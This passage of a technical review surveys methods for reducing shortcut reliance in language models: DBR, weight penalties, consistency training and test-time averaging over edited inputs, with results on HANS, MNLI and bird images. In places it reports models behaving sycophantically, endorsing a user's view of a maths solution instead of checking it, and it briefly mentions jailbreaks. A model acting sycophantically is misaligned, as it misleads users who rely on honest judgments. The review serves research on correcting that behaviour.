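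Bad edits did more damage when a shortcut remained uncovered, as the theory predicts. With only the background covered, a 5% rate of bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The predicted thresholds are less reliable. Alavi first predicted tolerances of 0.10 with one shortcut covered and 0.5 with both, which proved too high. A correction for unequal class sizes gave 0.03 and 0.21, which matched the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. In another test, on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear threshold.

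### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

Even perfect edits can make some predictions worse if they cover only some of the shortcuts. Consider the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". Word overlap suggests "entailment", while negation suggests the correct label, "contradiction". A model may get this pair right only because its negation shortcut outweighs its overlap shortcut. If DBR weakens only the negation shortcut, the model may switch to "entailment".

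In Alavi's linear model, each feature adds or subtracts the log-odds of its reliability *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the answer is correct when the total is positive. If the core feature has a reliability of 0.95, negation 0.90 and overlap 0.98, their log-odds are 2.94, 2.20 and 3.89.

| Group | Before covering negation | After covering negation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap misleads, negation helps | 2.94 + 2.20 − 3.89 = 1.25 | 2.94 − 3.89 = −0.95 |
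| Both mislead | 2.94 − 2.20 − 3.89 = −3.15 | 2.94 − 3.89 = −0.95 |

Covering negation causes the first group, previously classified correctly, to be misclassified. The second group is still misclassified, but by a smaller margin. In this model, covering a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The edits do not have to cover every shortcut, because every group is classified correctly once the core feature's log-odds exceed the total for the uncovered shortcuts.

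The bird photographs followed this pattern. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases.

This may partly explain Ravichander and colleagues' finding that debiasing against one cue made predictions follow another more closely. The remaining cue can determine more predictions without gaining any weight once the other cue no longer counteracts it.

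### Penalties that weaken real evidence

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found a related problem with penalties on a model's weights. They studied a final linear layer that receives known causes of the output, unknown causes, and shortcuts. The model cannot separate the unknown causes from the shortcuts, so a penalty meant for the shortcuts affects both.

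An L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, can make a model rely on a shortcut it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the output equals an unknown cause *U*, and a shortcut *S* has a correlation of 0.9 with *U*. Both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the model gives *U* a weight of 1 and *S* a weight of 0. A penalty of strength 0.1 lowers the weight on *U* to about 0.73 and raises the weight on *S* to about 0.23.

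Hong and colleagues claim to prove that an L2 penalty never increases a shortcut's weight, but this example and their own simulations contradict that. When the shortcut correlated with unknown causes in the simulations, L2 made the model depend on it more. So did L1, which penalises absolute weights, and EYE, which combines L1 and L2.

L1 favours solutions with few features, so it may keep one shortcut in place of several causes. For a shortcut *S* = *aC* + *bU*, where *C* is a known cause and *a* is positive, Hong and colleagues find that L1 removes the shortcut if *a* + *b* is at most 1. If the sum is greater, the model can make the same predictions with smaller total weights by using *S*. This condition applies when all three weights are penalised, although their main set-up does not penalise the weights on known causes.

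In a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known causes. When it correlated with unknown causes or was a noisy copy of the output, only causal effect regularisation worked. This method penalises a feature more heavily if its estimated effect on the output is small. In the simulations, Hong and colleagues set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so only this method used information about which feature was the shortcut.

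They also tested negation in MNLI. They kept only entailments and contradictions, and arranged the data so that negation words appeared in contradictions during training and in entailments during testing. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut features but also made the model worse at the task. On coloured images of digits, where colour predicted the label in training but not in testing, a suitable strength reduced reliance on colour without making the model worse at the task.

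These penalties act on weights, not on changes in output, so the results apply to DBR only by analogy. But distinguishing evidence from shortcuts is also difficult in DBR, which has no list of known causes to exempt. Li and colleagues could exempt negation words from masking, but DBR would then not directly reduce the negation shortcut. A conditional penalty, or extra training pairs in which negation occurs with every label, could reduce that shortcut without training the model to ignore "not".

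## Larger and prompted language models

Li and colleagues designed DBR for fine-tuned models such as BERT. They left to future work prompted models such as Llama-2 and Mistral, which take the task as written instructions and answer in text. They also plan to try replacing shortcut tokens with other words instead of masking them. How much a larger model would gain from such a method depends on how much it still relies on shortcuts.

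### What stronger models still get wrong

Better pre-training removes much of the HANS problem. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa-base scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, 22 points more than BERT. Alavi tested two further fine-tuned models and also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without training it on MNLI or including examples in the prompt.

Alavi also used the Shortcut Suite, which has six sets of 3,000 sentence pairs. Each set is built around one shortcut. Three sets cover the kinds of overlap in HANS, and the others cover negation, position and Biblical style. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

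| Model | MNLI | HANS | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | Suite average | Worst Suite set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.6 | 59.0 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 67.7 | 99.0 | 36.4 | 69.3 | 53.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 90.2 | 77.3 | 99.8 | 54.8 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 73.8 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 49.4 |

DeBERTa still wrongly answers "entailment" on 45% of the HANS non-entailments. Size alone does not explain its lead, because Qwen2.5-0.5B has more parameters and does worse. On the hardest of the six HANS groups, Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 6.4%, about the same as BERT's 5.8%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Alavi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for one epoch and BERT and DeBERTa for three.

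Training on rewritten sentence pairs helped these models less than it helped BERT, which had gained 4 to 6 points on HANS. DeBERTa rose from 77.3% to 79.3% after 12,000 further steps, a small gain but large compared with the variation between seeds. Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 67.7% to 68.7% after 3,000 steps, which could easily be chance. It improved more clearly on its worst Suite set, from 53.1% to 57.9%, but lost 0.6 points on MNLI. Methods that chose which kinds of rewrite to use did no better than using all 12.

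Pre-training helps with some shortcuts more than others. On toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst combination of identity group and label was 55.7%, 3.3 points below BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pre-training overcomes the overlap shortcut but does not stop models from associating mentions of a group with toxicity. One possible reason is that a model can learn from ordinary text that word order matters, but the same text may often mention certain groups in hostile contexts. Retraining RoBERTa's output layer on balanced data raised its accuracy on the worst combination to 72.1%.

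Alavi found a similar limit with images. On the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training rose from 54.7% for the smallest of six networks to 85.4% for the largest. Training on edited photographs that randomised both shortcuts brought all six to between 97% and 99%. The larger networks gained less from the edits, but all six did better with them.

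### A prompted model makes different mistakes

Prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more accurate on HANS non-entailments than on entailments, contrary to the usual pattern, so it has no general tendency to answer "entailment" when the words overlap. Its 75.5% on the entailments is close to the 75% that crowd workers scored.

But this model is much larger than the others and had already been trained to follow instructions, so avoiding fine-tuning on MNLI may not explain the result. HANS has been public since 2019 and may have been in the model's training data. Alavi ran the test only once.

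The model's 49.4% on its worst Suite set is the lowest in the table. If the Suite average covers the six shortcut sets, the model averages 73.8% on the other five, the same as its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. The weakness therefore seems confined to one kind of pair. The fine-tuned models lose accuracy more broadly, and DeBERTa's Suite average is almost 14 points below its MNLI score.

Prompting can also introduce shortcut reliance through the wording. CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Alavi used it on the bird photographs without any further training:

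| Wording of the descriptions | Smaller CLIP, worst group | Larger CLIP, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 73.6% | 83.5% |
| Plain class names | 46.3% | 74.3% |
| Habitats | 32.8% | 34.5% |

A prompt that mentions habitats can lead the model to classify the background instead of the bird. A single accuracy figure for a prompted model may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

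None of these models is a leading commercial system, and the largest has about 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how current flagship models handle the same shortcuts.

### What a generative model changes

DBR's penalty compares two short lists, each with one probability per label. It would work unchanged on a generative model that answers with a single token such as "yes" or "no". For longer answers, training cannot compare the probabilities of all possible token sequences, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens.

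Differences also accumulate along a sequence. If the next-token distributions after two prompts differ by an average KL divergence of 0.02 at each step, the divergence over a 200-token answer is 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole answers could then be close to its maximum of ln 2, where it would barely change as the model improved, so a practical penalty has to compare the distributions token by token.

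The irrelevant cue often differs too. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. They added a final sentence saying that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. A model that follows the user's view instead of checking the solution is sycophantic.

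One study tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on problems where the user's view tended to be wrong. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.113, so they ranked the incorrect solution higher in about 89% of pairs. They had acquired the shortcut of favouring the user's view without a fine-tuning dataset such as MNLI.

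Preference data are one possible source of shortcuts. Developers use people's choices between responses to train reward models, which score other models' responses. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search for surface patterns on RewardBench2, a benchmark of such choices. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting. In the maths part, an instructive opening phrase predicted the preferred response.

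They did not test a reward model, so these patterns are only correlations in the data, and some may not be shortcuts. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the preference label with an odds ratio of 161, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Training a reward model to ignore refusals would repeat the mistake of training BERT to ignore "not".

### Training a model to repeat its own clean answer

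Consistency training is the closest counterpart of DBR for generative models. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed one version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a question without the cue and save its response, including its written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is A.
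3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response to the question with the cue.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks not in the training data. It also reduced the effect of other kinds of cue by 37% on average, so the model had learned something more general than ignoring one phrase.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the tokens of the saved response, but it is closely related to a divergence penalty. If *p* is the original model's distribution over responses to the clean question and *q* is the trained model's distribution with the cue present, the expected loss is

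*H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term is the entropy of *p*, which training cannot change because the responses are already saved. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the clean behaviour, and doing so does not require listing every possible response.

Because *p* is fixed, the model cannot lower this loss by becoming less confident on the clean question, as it can with DBR's penalty. The method also needs no correct labels. However, if the model answers the clean question wrongly, training rewards the same wrong answer when the cue is present.

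Adding a user's opinion to the input is also safer than masking, because it should not change the right answer. For example, a user's opinion does not affect whether a proof is valid. The right answer could change if the added sentence contained evidence, such as a user correcting a fact about their own life.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with activation consistency training, which trains a model's internal activations for a prompt with a cue to match those for the clean prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Training on responses worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. DBR's penalty, like training on responses, acts only on the model's outputs.

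### Averaging over edits at test time

Matton and colleagues' method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, leaves the model unchanged. It writes one version of the input for each possible value of the shortcut, runs the model on every version, and takes a weighted average of the predicted probabilities. The answer is the same whichever version the user sent, as long as the weights do not depend on that version.

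One of their tasks was to decide from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Under the method's assumptions, each version shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount:

*λ*(*s*) = log(*P*(*s* | attorney) / *P*(*s* | paralegal))

This is 2.94 for men and −2.94 for women. If a biography's description of the work alone implies a 70% chance that the person is an attorney, the model will give the male version a probability of 0.98 and the female version 0.11.

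An equal average gives 0.54, which is too close to 0.5, but it still ranks different biographies correctly because every average rises with the evidence about the work. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights give the same AUROC as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut.

To recover 0.70, the weights must match how common each gender is among training biographies with the same description of work. Here they are 0.68 and 0.32, which gives 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.70. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version's text, so a version with twice the probability gets twice the weight.

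This estimate works only if the model's text probabilities reflect the same data as its classifications, so a final procedure, Select-CTTA, decides whether to trust it. It uses equal weights if any of three checks on unlabelled test data fails:

- The shortcut must change the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, because otherwise there is little to gain from estimating weights.
- No shortcut value may have a median weight above 0.8, which could mean that the edits to one value simply read more naturally.
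- The weights must rise and fall with the evidence for the label, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned the six models on data with a strong shortcut and tested them on data with the association reversed. They trained one version of each model to predict all the text and another to predict only the label. The table gives the average AUROC for these models and, for comparison, for models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut association.

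| Training | Task | Unedited input | Select-CTTA | Balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text | Maths | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| All text | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Label only | Maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Label only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| None | Maths | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

On occupations, averaging over edits equalled or nearly matched balanced fine-tuning. On maths, it was better in one case and clearly worse in the other. After label-only training, its probabilities were also less reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy about twice that of balanced fine-tuning.

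On maths without fine-tuning, averaging over the three opinions stops them from reversing the ranking, but the result of 0.609 is still not far above guessing. The remaining errors are probably due to the model's limited ability to check the solutions, which the method cannot improve.

A test that reverses the association is also the most favourable one for this method. Where gender still predicts occupation as it did in training, ignoring gender should make the predictions less accurate.

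This method adds work each time the model is used instead of during training, whereas a model trained with DBR takes no more computation to run than an ordinary BERT. The occupation task needs two predictions per biography and the maths task needs three per problem, and the edited inputs must also be written. A simple rule can add an opinion to a maths problem, but Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in biographies. Estimating the weights also requires the model's probability for every input token, which many commercial services do not provide, though equal weights can be used without it.

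The method also requires someone to name the shortcut and list its values, a requirement DBR tries to avoid. The theory covers two labels and assumes that an edit can change the shortcut without changing any relevant evidence. That assumption is realistic for a user's opinion and mostly realistic for gender in a biography. For negation in MNLI, an editor would have to express the same meaning without a negation word and check that the relation to the premise had not changed.
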